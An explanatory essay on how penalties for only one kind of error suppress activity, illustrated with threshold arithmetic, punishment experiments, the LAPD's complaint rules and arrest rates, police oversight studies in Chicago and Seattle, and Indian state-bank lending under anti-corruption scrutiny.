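# Punishing only one kind of error, and how it suppresses the activity itself

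## Two kinds of error and what happens when only one is punished

A one-sided penalty is a rule that punishes one kind of error and punishes the opposite kind little or not at all. Such rules exist in police oversight, in criminal law as it applies to bankers, in libel law, and in the training of language models (the programs behind chatbots). Authorities usually adopt them after someone has acted wrongly and harmed someone else. But people can also avoid acting wrongly by not acting at all, which is often easier than acting well.

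A school nurse has to decide whether to send home a child with a stomach ache. She makes an error of commission (acting when she should not have) if she sends him home and he turns out to be fine, and an error of omission (failing to act when she should have) if she keeps him in class and he turns out to have a contagious bug. If the head teacher reprimands her whenever a parent complains of having left work for nothing, but nobody ever traces an outbreak to a child she kept in school, she will send fewer children home. She will be no better at telling which children are ill, so some of those she keeps in school will be.

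### How sure one has to be before acting

A little algebra shows how far she will go. Let p be the chance that acting is right in a given case. A right action earns her B, a wrong one costs her L, and doing nothing earns and costs her nothing. On average, then, acting brings pB − (1 − p)L. That is better than nothing when pB is larger than (1 − p)L, and collecting the terms in p gives the condition

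p > L / (B + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, or how sure the decision-maker must be of being right before acting. It depends only on the ratio of L to B, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. With B fixed at 1, L is the penalty weight, often written λ, and the threshold is λ / (1 + λ).

Suppose the nurse sees 100 children, and the probability that sending a child home is right ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so it would be right for 50 of them. With B = 1 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.5. She sends home the 50 children above it, and since their probabilities average 0.75, she is right about 37.5 and wrong about 12.5. If L rises to 9, the threshold rises to 0.9. She then sends home only 10 children and is right about 9.5 and wrong about 0.5. The heavier penalty prevents 12 wrong decisions to send a child home, but also 28 right ones.

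| Loss for a wrong action (B = 1) | Threshold | Actions taken | Right | Wrong | Good actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 28.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 49.0 |

A head teacher who looks only at the children she sent home will be pleased, because the share of right decisions among them rose from 75% to 95%. But coverage, the share of cases in which she acts, fell from 50% to 10%, and no parent will complain about that drop.

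Each further error she avoids also requires giving up more good actions than the last. At a threshold of t, the next case she drops would have been right with probability t, so avoiding one more error means giving up t / (1 − t) good actions. Substituting the threshold formula for t gives exactly L / B. As L rises from 1 to 9, she gives up about 2.3 good actions per error avoided on average, but by the end she is giving up nine for each error.

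If a right action earns the decision-maker nothing (B = 0), the threshold is 1 however small L is, so even a mild reprimand is enough to stop her from acting whenever she is less than certain. If she also loses M for every good action she misses, the condition becomes p > L / (B + M + L). With L = 9 and B = 1, setting M at 8 brings the threshold back to 0.5. Someone who wants more action can therefore lower the penalty for wrong actions, reward right ones, or penalize missed good actions.

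People can act in line with this calculation without ever doing it. A nurse learns from reprimands which actions get her into trouble. A school that dismisses the nurses who draw complaints ends up with cautious nurses, even if none of them ever changed her habits. Engineers can get the same result when they train a program to increase a number called a reward, provided the program has some internal estimate of how likely it is to be right.

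### Why a penalty does not sharpen judgment

The nurse in the table never got better at telling sick children from well ones. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar and perception, distinguishes between how well someone can tell good cases from bad and the threshold they use to decide.

In the simplest version, the decision-maker has a single reading of the evidence in each case, such as an overall impression of how ill the child looks. Readings for well and sick children form two bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for the sick children. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The curves overlap, so wherever the nurse draws her line, some well children fall above it and some sick children fall below it. Raising the line reduces false alarms but increases misses,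 and reducing both requires a larger d′.

Suppose 50 of 100 children are sick, d′ is 2, and B is 1. When L is 1, the best line gives about 42 right actions and 8 wrong ones. When L is 9, the best line is higher and gives 23 right actions and 0.9 wrong ones. If L stays at 9 but the nurse has a better test that raises d′ to 3, she gets 39 right and 0.6 wrong. The better test recovers most of the lost right actions and also reduces the wrong ones, while moving the line cannot do both.

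Penalties can still improve judgment, because they change how much better judgment is worth. In the same example, going from a d′ of 2 to a d′ of 3 is worth about 9 points to the nurse when L is 1, and about 18 points when L is 9. If learning to use the better test takes effort equivalent to 12 points, she will learn it under the heavier penalty but not under the lighter one. This is a legitimate reason to punish errors of commission hard, but it has a limit. At L = 99 the gain from the better test drops back to about 16 points, and it keeps shrinking as L rises, because someone who rarely acts has little use for a better way of deciding when to act.

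### Four ways to respond

A penalty for wrong actions is meant to make people more careful. A nurse, for example, might take a child's temperature, ask what the child ate, and check again after twenty minutes. Errors then fall, while good actions hold steady or increase. This can happen only if a better test exists and the nurse has time to use it.

If she has no better test, she can raise her threshold and send home only the children who are obviously ill. She will then send home fewer healthy children by mistake, but also fewer sick ones.

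Withdrawal goes further than a high threshold because it means giving up the whole activity, including the parts one would have done well. It happens when the burdens of staying in the activity, such as training, insurance, or worry, outweigh the payoff. In the example with 100 evenly spread decisions, the nurse's total payoff is 25 points when L is 1 (37.5 minus 12.5) and 5 points when L is 9 (9.5 minus 4.5). If the burdens of the job amount to 10 points, she keeps it under the light penalty and quits under the heavy one, so the 9.5 good actions she would still have taken are lost too. People may also withdraw because they expect the authorities to punish some lawful conduct by mistake.

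The last response is concealment, in which people keep making the punished error but hide it or move it to where nobody counts it. The nurse rings the mother and suggests that she collect her son, so the record shows a parent's request. The child still misses school unnecessarily. Concealment can be worse than no penalty, because the head teacher loses information that might have led to a better test.

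All four look alike in the head teacher's records, because recorded errors of commission fall in every case. To tell them apart, she would need to know how many children the nurse saw, how many the nurse sent home, and what happened to those kept at school. A system that punishes only one kind of error tends not to collect that last piece of information, for the same reason that it doesn't punish omissions.

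### When unequal penalties are right

The penalties for the two errors need not be equal. If a mistaken decision to operate does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the surgeon should be 90% sure before operating. Preventing the 12 errors would then have justified losing the 28 good actions that the heavy penalty also removed. The penalties are too one-sided only when they are more unequal than the harms.

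The 100 decisions can be scored again by their effect on everyone, with each right action counted as 1 unit of good and each wrong one as the amount of harm in the left-hand column.

| Real harm of a wrong action | Net good with L = 1 | Net good with L = 3 | Net good with L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 18.75 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 12.5 | 8 |
| 9 | −75 | −6.25 | 5 |

In each row, the best penalty equals the harm, but setting it too low can do much more damage than setting it too high. A penalty of 9 for a harm of 1 wastes 16 of the 25 units available, while a penalty of 1 for a harm of 9 turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 75. So, at least in this example, a regulator who doesn't know how harmful the errors are has some reason to prefer a stricter penalty.

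That reason weakens when inaction also does harm. The table scores a missed good action as zero, but a sick child whom the nurse keeps in class infects others, which is worse than zero. If missing a good action does 1 unit of harm in addition to losing 1 unit of good, the right threshold for a harm of 9 falls from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82. Most real disagreements about one-sided penalties are about how much harm inaction does, and usually nobody has measured it.

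A penalty that looks one-sided can correct an existing bias. A salesman on commission earns something on every contract he signs, good or bad, so his B is large before any rule applies to him. A rule that punishes only bad contracts may bring his threshold closer to where it should be. A person's threshold depends on everything that happens to them after each kind of error, including the effects on their pay, reputation and conscience as well as any penalty in the written rule.

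### Why penalties become one-sided

Unequal penalties are a concern because they don't always match unequal harms. Several factors unrelated to harm lower the penalties for errors of omission.

Errors of commission are punished more partly because they are more visible. A wrongful action has a victim who knows who did it, whereas a failure to act often has victims who do not know that anyone could have helped. Oversight bodies that rely on complaints therefore learn mostly about errors of commission. Omissions are also harder to prove. Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, give the example of an air traffic controller. If she tells a pilot that no collision is coming when one is, the cockpit recorder captures her words. If she says nothing, there may be no evidence of whether she chose to stay silent or had fainted. Handfield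 and colleagues also cite experiments by the psychologist Peter DeScioli and others, who found that people condemn harmful omissions more when they leave physical evidence, even when the intention is equally bad.

The two kinds of error also differ in how many people one would have to punish. Usually one person leaves a piece of litter on a beach, but everyone who walked past could have picked it up, so punishing people for failing to clean up may mean punishing fifty people instead of one.

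Handfield and colleagues tested whether people try to deter harm with as little punishment as possible, in four experiments with 580 subjects in 123 groups. In the main one, 210 people played a repeated game for money in groups of five. In each round, one player could gain 40 units by pressing a red button, which cost a victim 120. Two other players could each press a green button, which restored the victim's money at a cost of 40 units, shared if both pressed. A bystander could then propose fines of up to 30 units per person, separately for pressing red and for failing to press green. The victim had to approve the fines, and the bystander and victim together paid 1 unit for every 3 they took away. Every group also played a reversed version, in which two players had to press red to cause the harm and only one could undo it. Anyone who wanted to deter the harm with the fewest fines would punish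 the action in the first version and the omission in the reversed one.

On the whole the bystanders did not do that. Where there were two possible rescuers, they proposed to fine only the action in 15% of the harmful rounds, only the omissions in 5%, and both in 35%. In the reversed version, where fining the omission was the cheaper policy, the figures were 11%, 5% and 36%. The gap between 11% and 5% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but in 32 of 37 groups the average fine was higher for acting than for failing to act. Allowing for other factors, bystanders were willing to spend about 1.1 units more on punishing an act than an omission, and about half a unit less on punishing someone who shared the responsibility with another player. So the saving in punishments had some influence, roughly half as strong as the preference for punishing acts. Handfield and colleagues call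 this limited support for the efficiency explanation, which seems right. Efficiency may still explain why legislators write rules against actions, since they pay for enforcement across a whole society and not for one round of a game.

A follow-up with 138 people made the two sides equal in number, with two people who pressed red and two who could have rescued. In all 23 groups, the average proposed punishment was heavier for acts than for omissions, at 4.17 units against 1.17.

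Views about fairness did predict the lopsided punishing. In the main experiment, 51% of subjects thought it fairer to punish the harmful act than the harmful omission, 30% thought the two equally fair, and 19% thought it fairer to punish the omission. The statistical model predicted that a person who most strongly favored punishing the act would spend 2.6 units more on punishing an act than an omission, while a person who thought the two equally fair would spend only 0.6 units more. The experimenters did not manipulate these views, and they asked about them after the game, so some subjects may have been justifying what they had already done. The harmful act also came before the omission in every version, which could have affected who seemed responsible.

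People punished omissions more often than the experimenters expected. Of the 110 subjects in the main experiment who could punish both actions and omissions and who proposed any fines, 86 proposed one for an omission. Everyone in this game could see who had refused to help, and refusing took a deliberate choice. Under those conditions people are fairly willing to punish inaction, which suggests that the one-sidedness in real institutions comes more from what their records show and what enforcement costs than from a fixed moral instinct.

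### "Asymmetric Justice"

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made the broadest version of the argument in a 2019 essay, "Asymmetric Justice". In a symmetric moral system, good deeds add points, bad deeds subtract them, and justice follows the total. In an asymmetric system, bad deeds count against a person and good deeds count for nothing. He argues that the asymmetric system ends up opposed to action itself. Most actions are harmless, but anyone who takes enough of them will eventually do something bad, even with good intentions and full knowledge of the rules. Every person, company or group that acts therefore becomes guilty, and only those that do nothing stay innocent. He illustrates a related system with the television comedy *The Good Place*, in which nobody has earned a place in heaven for centuries. A shopper in the show loses points for buying a tomato because the owner of the tomato company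 turns out to be a bad man.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a careful person makes an error in 1% of her actions. She has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 actions, and less than a 1% chance in 500. A colleague who makes an error in 10% of his actions but takes only five has a 59% chance of making none. A system that counts only errors will tend to rank him above her, even though she is more careful and does more. Counting errors per action would fix this, but she could still improve her rate by avoiding difficult cases, as the nurse did.

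People keep score this way only in part. Johnson and Ahn's *Principles of karmic accounting* reports nine studies of how people weigh someone's good acts against their bad ones. Good acts partly offset bad ones, so the pure form of the asymmetric system does not describe ordinary moral judgment. The offset depends rather little on how large the acts are, and more on their order and on whether the person helped is the person harmed. A nurse's record of catching many real infections therefore probably won't cancel out one parent's anger.

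Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, similarly found that blame is generally more extreme than praise, which makes L larger than B in the threshold formula even without an official rule. Tan, Anderson and Basu (2025), in *Is an eye truly for an eye?*, found in four experiments with 1,617 people that the size of an act affects judgments of good acts more than judgments of bad ones. If small wrongs draw nearly as much blame as larger ones, a person who fears blame gains little by making smaller mistakes and more by avoiding situations where she could make one.

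*The Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics* (2015), an essay on a related idea, describes a harsher pattern. Its title refers to an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which observing a thing changes it. The essay describes how anyone who notices or interacts with a problem can be blamed for it, even if they made it slightly better, because they could have done more. Omission is punished here, but only for people who got involved. B, the payoff from a right action, is then negative, so no degree of certainty makes it worth acting.

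There is a good reply to Mowshowitz in the case of criminal courts. If a court subtracted good deeds from bad ones, a generous man could commit assault without being punished, and hardly anybody wants that. Courts can reasonably count only the bad because the criminal law mostly forbids things, such as burglary, that people can avoid while leading full lives. His argument has force where some errors are an unavoidable part of the work. A police officer who makes arrests for twenty years will get some of them wrong however careful she is, and she can be sure of avoiding wrongful arrests only if she makes no arrests at all.

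## Arrests in Los Angeles after every complaint was investigated

In 1998 the Los Angeles Police Department began to investigate every complaint against its officers, however trivial. By 2002 officers were making 40% fewer arrests per reported crime. The department then relaxed the rule, and by 2006 arrests per crime were back to their original level. The economist Canice Prendergast (2021) argues in *Drive and Wave* that the rule caused the fall and that relaxing it caused the recovery. His title comes from the officers' name for driving past in the patrol car without stopping.

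### The two rule changes

The 1998 rule followed a scandal in an anti-gang squad in the Rampart area. One officer robbed a bank. Another, Rafael Perez, stole three kilos of cocaine from the evidence room and later gave evidence against his colleagues. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions, and the department paid $125 million to settle lawsuits.

Until then, supervisors had settled many complaints informally. The department's inspector general found that nobody knew how many complaints there were, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New LAPD Complaint-Logging System Makes Mark* (1998). Under the new system, every complaint went to the Internal Affairs Division. The number of recorded complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998 and 9,244 in 2000. Officials told the newspaper that the department was recording more of the complaints it received, and that the public wasn't complaining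 more.

Internal Affairs upheld about half of the complaints. The department removed an average of 13 officers a year for wrongdoing between 1992 and 1997, then 60 in 1998 and 44 in 1999. Investigations took 8.8 months on average in 1999, and an officer with an open complaint could not get a promotion or a transfer. At the end of 2000, 9,512 complaints were pending in a force of about 10,000, so complaints were holding back many officers who had done nothing wrong. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake, and 58% said that a complaint from the public had harmed their career.

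The backlog eventually led the police department to change how it handled complaints. A consent decree, a reform agreement between the city and the federal Department of Justice, took effect in June 2001. It kept the complaints procedure but required the police department to resolve each complaint within five months. In 2002 the department met that deadline for only 51% of complaints. The city's charter also barred any suspension or dismissal more than a year after the department discovered the offense, and 231 cases exceeded that limit in 2002. On November 15, 2002, the decree's monitor warned that the backlog threatened the whole agreement. Five days later the department announced that commanding officers could label a complaint "non-disciplinary" and close it.

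Officially, the new label did not cover complaints of unauthorized force, discrimination, unlawful searches or dishonesty, but the department almost stopped upholding serious complaints from the public too. It still received more than 5,000 complaints a year, but the number it upheld fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005. Across the final quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, it upheld 8 of 821 complaints of unauthorized force and none of 150 complaints of racial profiling. It upheld 274 of 315 complaints about avoidable car collisions, which mostly came from inside the department. The share of officers who said a complaint had hurt their career had fallen from 58% to 23% by 2009.

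### How an officer decides whether to stop the car

In Prendergast's model, a police officer responding to a crime decides whether to engage, meaning to go after the suspect, which takes effort. If he engages, he decides whether to use excessive force, which in the model covers anything beyond his legal authority. He values arrests, and engaging makes an arrest more likely, while excessive force makes it more likely still. The suspect complains if she believes he used excessive force, and the victim complains if she believes he did nothing. The department investigates some complaints and punishes him when a complaint is credible.

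One assumption is that the officer does not fully control what happens. An encounter can get out of hand even if he meant to stay within the law, or investigators can mistake proper conduct for misconduct. Without this assumption, a well-behaved officer would have nothing to fear from suspects' complaints.

Some invented numbers show how the choices compare. Suppose an arrest is worth 10 points to the officer. Engaging costs him 1 point of effort and raises the chance of an arrest by 0.3, and force raises it by another 0.1. The penalty is 40 points, a complaint is credible half the time, and an encounter goes the way he intended 80% of the time. Let s be the chance that the department investigates a suspect's complaint and v the chance that it investigates a victim's. Leaving out the arrests that would happen anyway, his average payoffs are:

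- engaging with force: 4 − 1 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 40)s = 3 − 16s
- engaging without force: 3 − 1 − (0.2 × 0.5 × 40)s = 2 − 4s
- doing nothing: −(0.5 × 40)v = −20v

If the department never investigates victims' complaints, driving past is worth zero to the officer, force is worth 3 − 16s, and restraint is worth 2 − 4s. Force is therefore his best choice when s is below 1/12, restraint when s is between 1/12 and 1/2, and driving past when s is above 1/2.

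| Chance of investigating a suspect's complaint (s) | Engage with force | Engage without force | Do nothing | Officer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0 | Force |
| 0.3 | −1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | Engage without force |
| 0.7 | −8.2 | −0.8 | 0 | Drive past |

So oversight by suspects improves the officer's conduct up to a point, beyond which he stops working. A department that raises s sharply can push an officer from using force straight to doing nothing. It can also cause an officer who was already behaving properly to stop working.

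But if the department also listens to victims, with v at 0.1, the officer loses 2 points by doing nothing. He loses that much by engaging without force only if the department investigates every complaint from a suspect, so he never has a reason to disengage. The threshold at which he gives up force stays at 1/12, so the department keeps the benefit of listening to suspects.

More reliable encounters and investigations would also help. If the officer's conduct matched his intentions 90% of the time, engaging without force would be worth 2 − 2s to him, and he would keep working even with no oversight by victims. He would give up force earlier, at s = 1/16. A bigger reward for arrests is a worse remedy. Doubling it to 20 would keep him engaged, but he would continue using force until s reached 1/6, and Prendergast warns that such rewards would encourage false arrests. Prendergast is also wary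 of body cameras, because they make suspects' complaints more credible and do little for victims'. If every suspect's complaint were credible, both switching points in the example would halve, and the officer would start driving past at s = 1/4.

### Which arrests fell

Arrests per crime fell by 29% for what American police statistics call Part 1 offenses, which are serious crimes such as homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft. That was a smaller drop than for all crimes together. The overall rate fell at 17 of the department's 18 stations after 1998 and rose at 17 of them after 2002. Most of the drop came in 2000. Prendergast attributes the delay to the slow complaints process, since officers needed time to see what was happening to their colleagues.

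Arrests for violent crimes fell about as much as arrests for lesser ones, so officers were not dropping only unimportant arrests. For homicides, arrests per crime fell from 1.08 to 0.67. Arrests also fell by a similar proportion relative to the number of telephone calls the department received and the number of units it sent out, so the drop probably wasn't caused by a change in what officers recorded as a crime.

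Narcotics arrests fell by about 45% by 2002 and recovered completely by 2006, and prostitution arrests fell by 40%. These crimes usually have no victim to call the police, so there is no record when an officer ignores one. Officers told an independent panel reviewing the Rampart scandal that they now acted only on radio calls, because then they did not have to justify approaching someone. Without a call, they often chose to "smile and wave," according to a passage of the panel's report that ProMarket quotes.

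Arrests for other crimes fell only a little less than narcotics arrests, and Prendergast's station-by-station regressions show no clear pattern. If fear of victims' complaints had kept officers working on those other crimes, arrests for them should have fallen much less. He concludes that victims had little influence over officers for any kind of crime, and the disciplinary records support this. In the first quarter of 2005 the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, but only nine involved a failure to investigate a crime properly. Most of the rest were breaches of procedure. Since only about a fifth of serious crimes lead to an arrest, a victim who hears nothing can't easily tell whether the officer neglected the case or it was just hard to solve.

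After the department relaxed the rule in 2002, other kinds of police activity rose along with arrests. Recorded uses of force rose from 1,653 in 2002 to 2,139 in 2003, and force per serious crime rose by more than a third and stayed there. Street stops rose 49%, from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006. (Prendergast's text gives increases of 60% and 70%, which are larger than his yearly counts support.) The rise in force suggests that the strict rule had been preventing some of what it was meant to prevent, though in the model an officer can also avoid using force by never leaving his car.

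### Whether the rule was the cause

A change in crime that made arrests harder across Los Angeles is an unlikely explanation for the fall and rebound in LAPD arrests. Prendergast compares the LAPD with the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby cities with a similar population and made no change to its oversight in these years. The department's arrests per crime never moved by more than 4% after 1998. Nine of its stations are surrounded by areas that the LAPD's West Bureau patrols, and those stations saw little change either. Arrests inside LAPD territory by other agencies, mainly the California Highway Patrol and the FBI, also showed no matching fall and rebound.

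Evidence from the Sheriff's Department casts some doubt on the idea that investigating every complaint is enough to stop police from working. The department had already used a similar complaints system for five years when the LAPD adopted its own. Merrick Bobb, who advised both departments, told the Los Angeles Times in February 1998 that deputies' arrests had not fallen and that he expected the same at the LAPD. If he was right, the harm in the LAPD probably came from what it added to the investigations, such as the dismissals and the long freezes on promotion. Prendergast has no figures on how the Sheriff's Department punished deputies, so his data cannot show which part mattered most.

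A scandal can also change policing without any new rule, because residents stop cooperating and officers become demoralized. Prendergast replies that the scandal dates from 1997 and 1998, while arrests fell mainly in 2000. But the scandal was still in the news in 2000, which weakens his reply. The *New York Times* covered it that October, and the independent panel reported in November. His comparison with the beating of Rodney King is better evidence. The acquittal of the officers in that case led to six days of unrest in 1992, but a similar measure of arrests per crime fell by only 18% between 1990–91 and 1992–96, compared with 39% after the new complaints rule.

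The 2002 change gives Prendergast a cleaner test, because the cause was a backlog of paperwork and few people outside the department knew about it. But William Bratton, who presented the new procedure, had only just become chief, and a new chief can raise arrests in many ways. Prendergast does not mention Bratton when he discusses rival explanations. The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky said in ABC7's *LAPD reforms provide example for other cities* that Bratton emphasized community policing and made clear that he would not tolerate excessive force. If so, his leadership might explain more stops and arrests, but it would not easily explain more force.

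The full return to the 1998 level appears only when less serious crimes are included. Arrests per serious crime had recovered only half of their decline by 2006, and some of that recovery came from a new definition of aggravated assault. Compared with the surrounded sheriff's stations, the LAPD's arrest rates for serious crimes other than aggravated assault were about a fifth to a quarter lower in 1999–2002 than before, and still about 15% to 20% lower in 2003–2006, though these later estimates are uncertain. The evidence that the strict rule reduced arrests is therefore stronger than the evidence that relaxing it restored them.

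### Homicides

Homicides in LAPD territory rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while those in the Sheriff's area did not change. By 2006, LAPD homicides had fallen by 35% from their 2002 level, while the Sheriff's rose by 5% on average. Prendergast singles out homicide because criminals could plausibly notice the drop in arrests. Arrests per homicide fell by more than a third, whereas the chance of an arrest for burglary fell only from 17% to 12%.

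Prendergast believes that the change in policing affected homicides, but he notes that they had already been falling faster in LAPD territory than in the Sheriff's area before 1998. The link is also uncertain because much of the variation came from gang killings, which can rise and fall in waves regardless of policing. A surge in killings can also overload detectives and lower the arrest rate, so the rise in homicides may have partly caused the fall in arrests. Homicides rose at 11 of the 18 stations in 1999–2002, a much less uniform pattern than the fall in arrests. He draws no conclusion about crime as a whole, because the LAPD's record in those years does not stand out from those of other California cities.

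### Good arrests and bad ones

Fewer arrests can mean fewer wrongful ones. If officers had dropped 40% of their arrests at random, they would have made 40% fewer wrongful arrests too. A higher threshold for arrest would lead them to drop the weakest cases first, which might have reduced wrongful arrests even more. Prendergast similarly says that if some arrests depended on illegal force, losing those arrests could be a gain. He declines to call the overall result inefficient, because people disagree about how to weigh harm by the police against crimes solved.

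His data do not cover convictions, so they do not show how many of the lost arrests would have led to one. Arrests for violent crime fell, so officers probably gave up some good arrests as well as bad ones. The arrest rate also fell about 10% more for the average Hispanic resident than for the average white resident. Whether this left Hispanic residents less protected or spared them bad arrests depends on which arrests officers stopped making.

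*The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) followed arrests in Chicago into court. It compared officers who worked the same shift in the same area but had drawn different numbers of complaints the year before. Arrests by the most complained-about officers were 10.5% less likely to lead to charges than arrests by officers with no complaints, and 14% more likely to end in a "not guilty" verdict. After a court ruled in March 2014 that the public could see officers' complaint records, officers made fewer arrests that ended without charges or in an acquittal, which is what one would hope for from oversight.

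But the officers with no complaints improved the most, and those with many complaints improved the least. Ba and colleagues found signs that the most complained-about officers were withdrawing from police work after the police union's president wrote to members about the ruling. Their withdrawal may do less damage than withdrawal by other officers, since more of their arrests were bad.

### Oversight without withdrawal

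Other research from Chicago shows that officers who fear complaints do not always work less. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera studied memos in which the police union warned officers what complaints could do to their careers. The memos went only to officers, so they could not have changed how residents behaved. Serious complaints fell after the memos, but crime and officers' effort did not change. Rivera (2023) reports in his doctoral thesis that after a major scandal in the same city, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose.

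*Policing the Police* (2020), by the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, suggests a similar effect from federal investigations of police departments. When an investigation followed a viral incident, police activity fell and crime rose. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced. When there had been no viral incident, the amount of policing did not change and crime fell.

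These results seriously challenge a simple reading of Los Angeles, where the strict rule also followed a scandal. But they don't refute Prendergast's model, in which moderate oversight improves conduct and only heavy oversight leads to withdrawal. The union memos may have made complaints only slightly riskier for officers, while the LAPD roughly quadrupled its dismissals and blocked promotions for months at a time. This explanation reconciles the two cities after the fact, and testing it would require measuring how likely officers in each city thought they were to be punished.

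Chicago assigned complaints to supervising investigators almost at random, which provides some of the best evidence on the effects of investigations themselves. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) compares officers whose cases went to investigators who opened more or fewer full inquiries. Before a scandal, officers with the stricter investigators made more arrests, and after it they made fewer. The same oversight can therefore have opposite effects depending on what else officers fear. Discipline may also have no effect. Mikdash (2023) found that neither upheld allegations nor suspensions changed how many arrests officers made or how much force they used.

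Officers in Seattle did withdraw, but with little apparent harm. Campbell's *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (2025) examined a federal investigation that ran from March to December 2011 without much public outrage. The investigation did not require officers to change anything while it lasted, but they cut the stops they made on their own initiative by 24%. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and Campbell's estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity had made up 55% of all stops but accounted for over 90% of the reduction. Officers seem to have given up stops that did little to prevent crime. They also wrote arrest reports that were 26% longer, which could reflect greater care or just self-protection.

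The Seattle result shows that the consequences of officers doing less depend heavily on what they stop doing. An officer who skips a pointless traffic stop reduces the risk of harming someone and gives up almost nothing of value, which is not true of an officer who stops pursuing robbery suspects. Campbell had no data on complaints, so he could not check whether misconduct fell along with the stops.

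### Complaints in Los Angeles today

The LAPD still struggles with its complaints system. *Organizational Assessment of the Los Angeles Police Department* (Donohue, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, found that about 89% of officers who answered a survey agreed that the system discourages proactive police work. The department receives more than 3,700 complaint cases a year. Commanders can see an officer's open cases when they choose whom to promote. Even when video or other evidence proved a common minor complaint false, the department finished only about a third of the investigations within 150 days.

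Those answers may reflect resentment more than any effect on arrests. In a 2003 survey, over 90% of officers also said the threat of complaints kept them from being proactive, yet arrests began to recover that year. Officers also face very little risk of formal punishment for some kinds of misconduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of complaints, few punished* (2026), the LAPD received thousands of complaints of biased policing over the past decade and fired one officer for it, who is appealing. The system can therefore burden officers with long investigations while giving people with serious complaints little chance of success.

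The fired officer belonged to an anti-gang squad in the San Fernando Valley. Internal investigators found that the squad had not properly documented hundreds of stops and had at times failed to turn on cameras. In Prendergast's model, an officer can avoid complaints only by behaving well or by driving past, but real officers can also conceal what they do. When they do, the recorded number of stops is weak evidence of whether they have withdrawn.

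The current chief, Jim McDonnell, has proposed quick reviews of complaints that are easy to check (CalMatters, 2025). In the model, this would reduce the harm a false complaint does to an officer who did nothing wrong, while leaving the penalty for real misconduct in place. The reviews would not give victims any more influence. *Going the Extra Mile* (2025), another study of Chicago, finds that the burden of making a complaint deters potential crime victims seeking help more than anyone else. Prendergast suggests that supervisors check unsolved cases at random to see whether the officer followed them up. Counting arrests would not work as well, because a street officer in Los Angeles arrests only five or six people a year for serious crimes, too few to tell an idle officer from an unlucky one.

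## Bank lending in India under threat of prosecution

Loan officers in India's state-owned banks counted as public servants, so the country's anti-corruption law applied to their decisions. Under that law, an official whose decision brought someone else a direct financial gain had to prove that he was not corrupt, and nearly every loan benefits the borrower. An officer could face an inquiry by the Central Vigilance Commission, a federal anti-corruption body, if a loan went bad, but he faced no consequences for refusing a loan that the borrower would have repaid.

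In *Default and Punishment* (2009), Banerjee, Cole and Duflo measured how lending changed when the risk of an inquiry rose. After a fraud was discovered at a branch, its lending fell about 20% behind that of other branches over the next two to three years.

### What an officer gained by lending

An officer gained very little by lending well. Pay rose mainly with seniority, and promotions depended only slightly on performance. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, constantly urged banks to lend more, but nobody rewarded an officer for a good loan or penalized him for being too cautious. B in the threshold formula was therefore close to zero, so even a small risk of an inquiry could outweigh it. An inquiry could last for years, during which the officer might lose his duties or a promotion, even if the Commission later cleared him.

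Cutting a customer's credit was also risky, because the customer might complain, so the safest course was to repeat last year's decision. *What do banks (not) do?* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2004) examined loan files from a state-owned bank with a reputation for efficiency. In 64% of cases, a firm got exactly as much credit as the year before, although sales had risen in 73% of cases and most firms had already reached their credit limit. Where the officer had calculated how much a firm needed, the bank granted less in 60% of cases.

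Firms that were losing money also usually got the same loan again. Banerjee and Duflo suspect that this caused many of the bank's bad loans, because officers did not cut off failing firms while the bank could still recover its money. If they are right, a rule against bad lending may have increased it by making it riskier for an officer to change a loan than to leave it alone.

A change of policy in 1998 showed that the bank had been missing good loans. Indian banks had to make 40% of their loans to a "priority sector" that included small firms, and the government raised the size limit to include larger ones. The bank then lent more to the newly eligible firms. As Banerjee, Cole and Duflo explain in *Banking Reform in India* (2004), a firm that already has all the credit it wants will use a cheaper loan to pay off other debts, so its sales won't grow. These firms' sales did grow, by about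 0.75% for each extra 1% of credit, and an extra rupee of credit brought in about 0.9 rupees of profit. When the government reversed most of the change in 2000, sales and profits fell by similar proportions. The extra loans of 1998 did not go bad more often than earlier ones. These results come from a single bank, though, and don't show that fear of prosecution caused the lack of lending.

### Why more scrutiny means smaller loans

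The model in *Default and Punishment* describes an honest officer, who never steals or takes bribes. He earns a small amount C for each rupee he lends and pays a penalty if the borrower defaults. If he lends k rupees, his average payoff is

Ck − d(k) × m × F(k),

where d(k) is the chance of default, m is the intensity of scrutiny, and F(k) is the penalty for defaulting on a loan of that size. Larger loans are more likely to default, so beyond a certain size the added risk outweighs the added earnings. When m rises, that size shrinks. If the chance of default and the penalty both rise in proportion to the loan, for example, doubling the scrutiny halves the loan he prefers to make.

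Lending can stay low after the scrutiny ends. An officer learns whether a new firm is any good by lending to it, but he learns little from a small loan because even a bad firm can often repay it. After a year of small loans, he knows less about his new borrowers than he would have if he had lent more, so he lends them less the following year as well.

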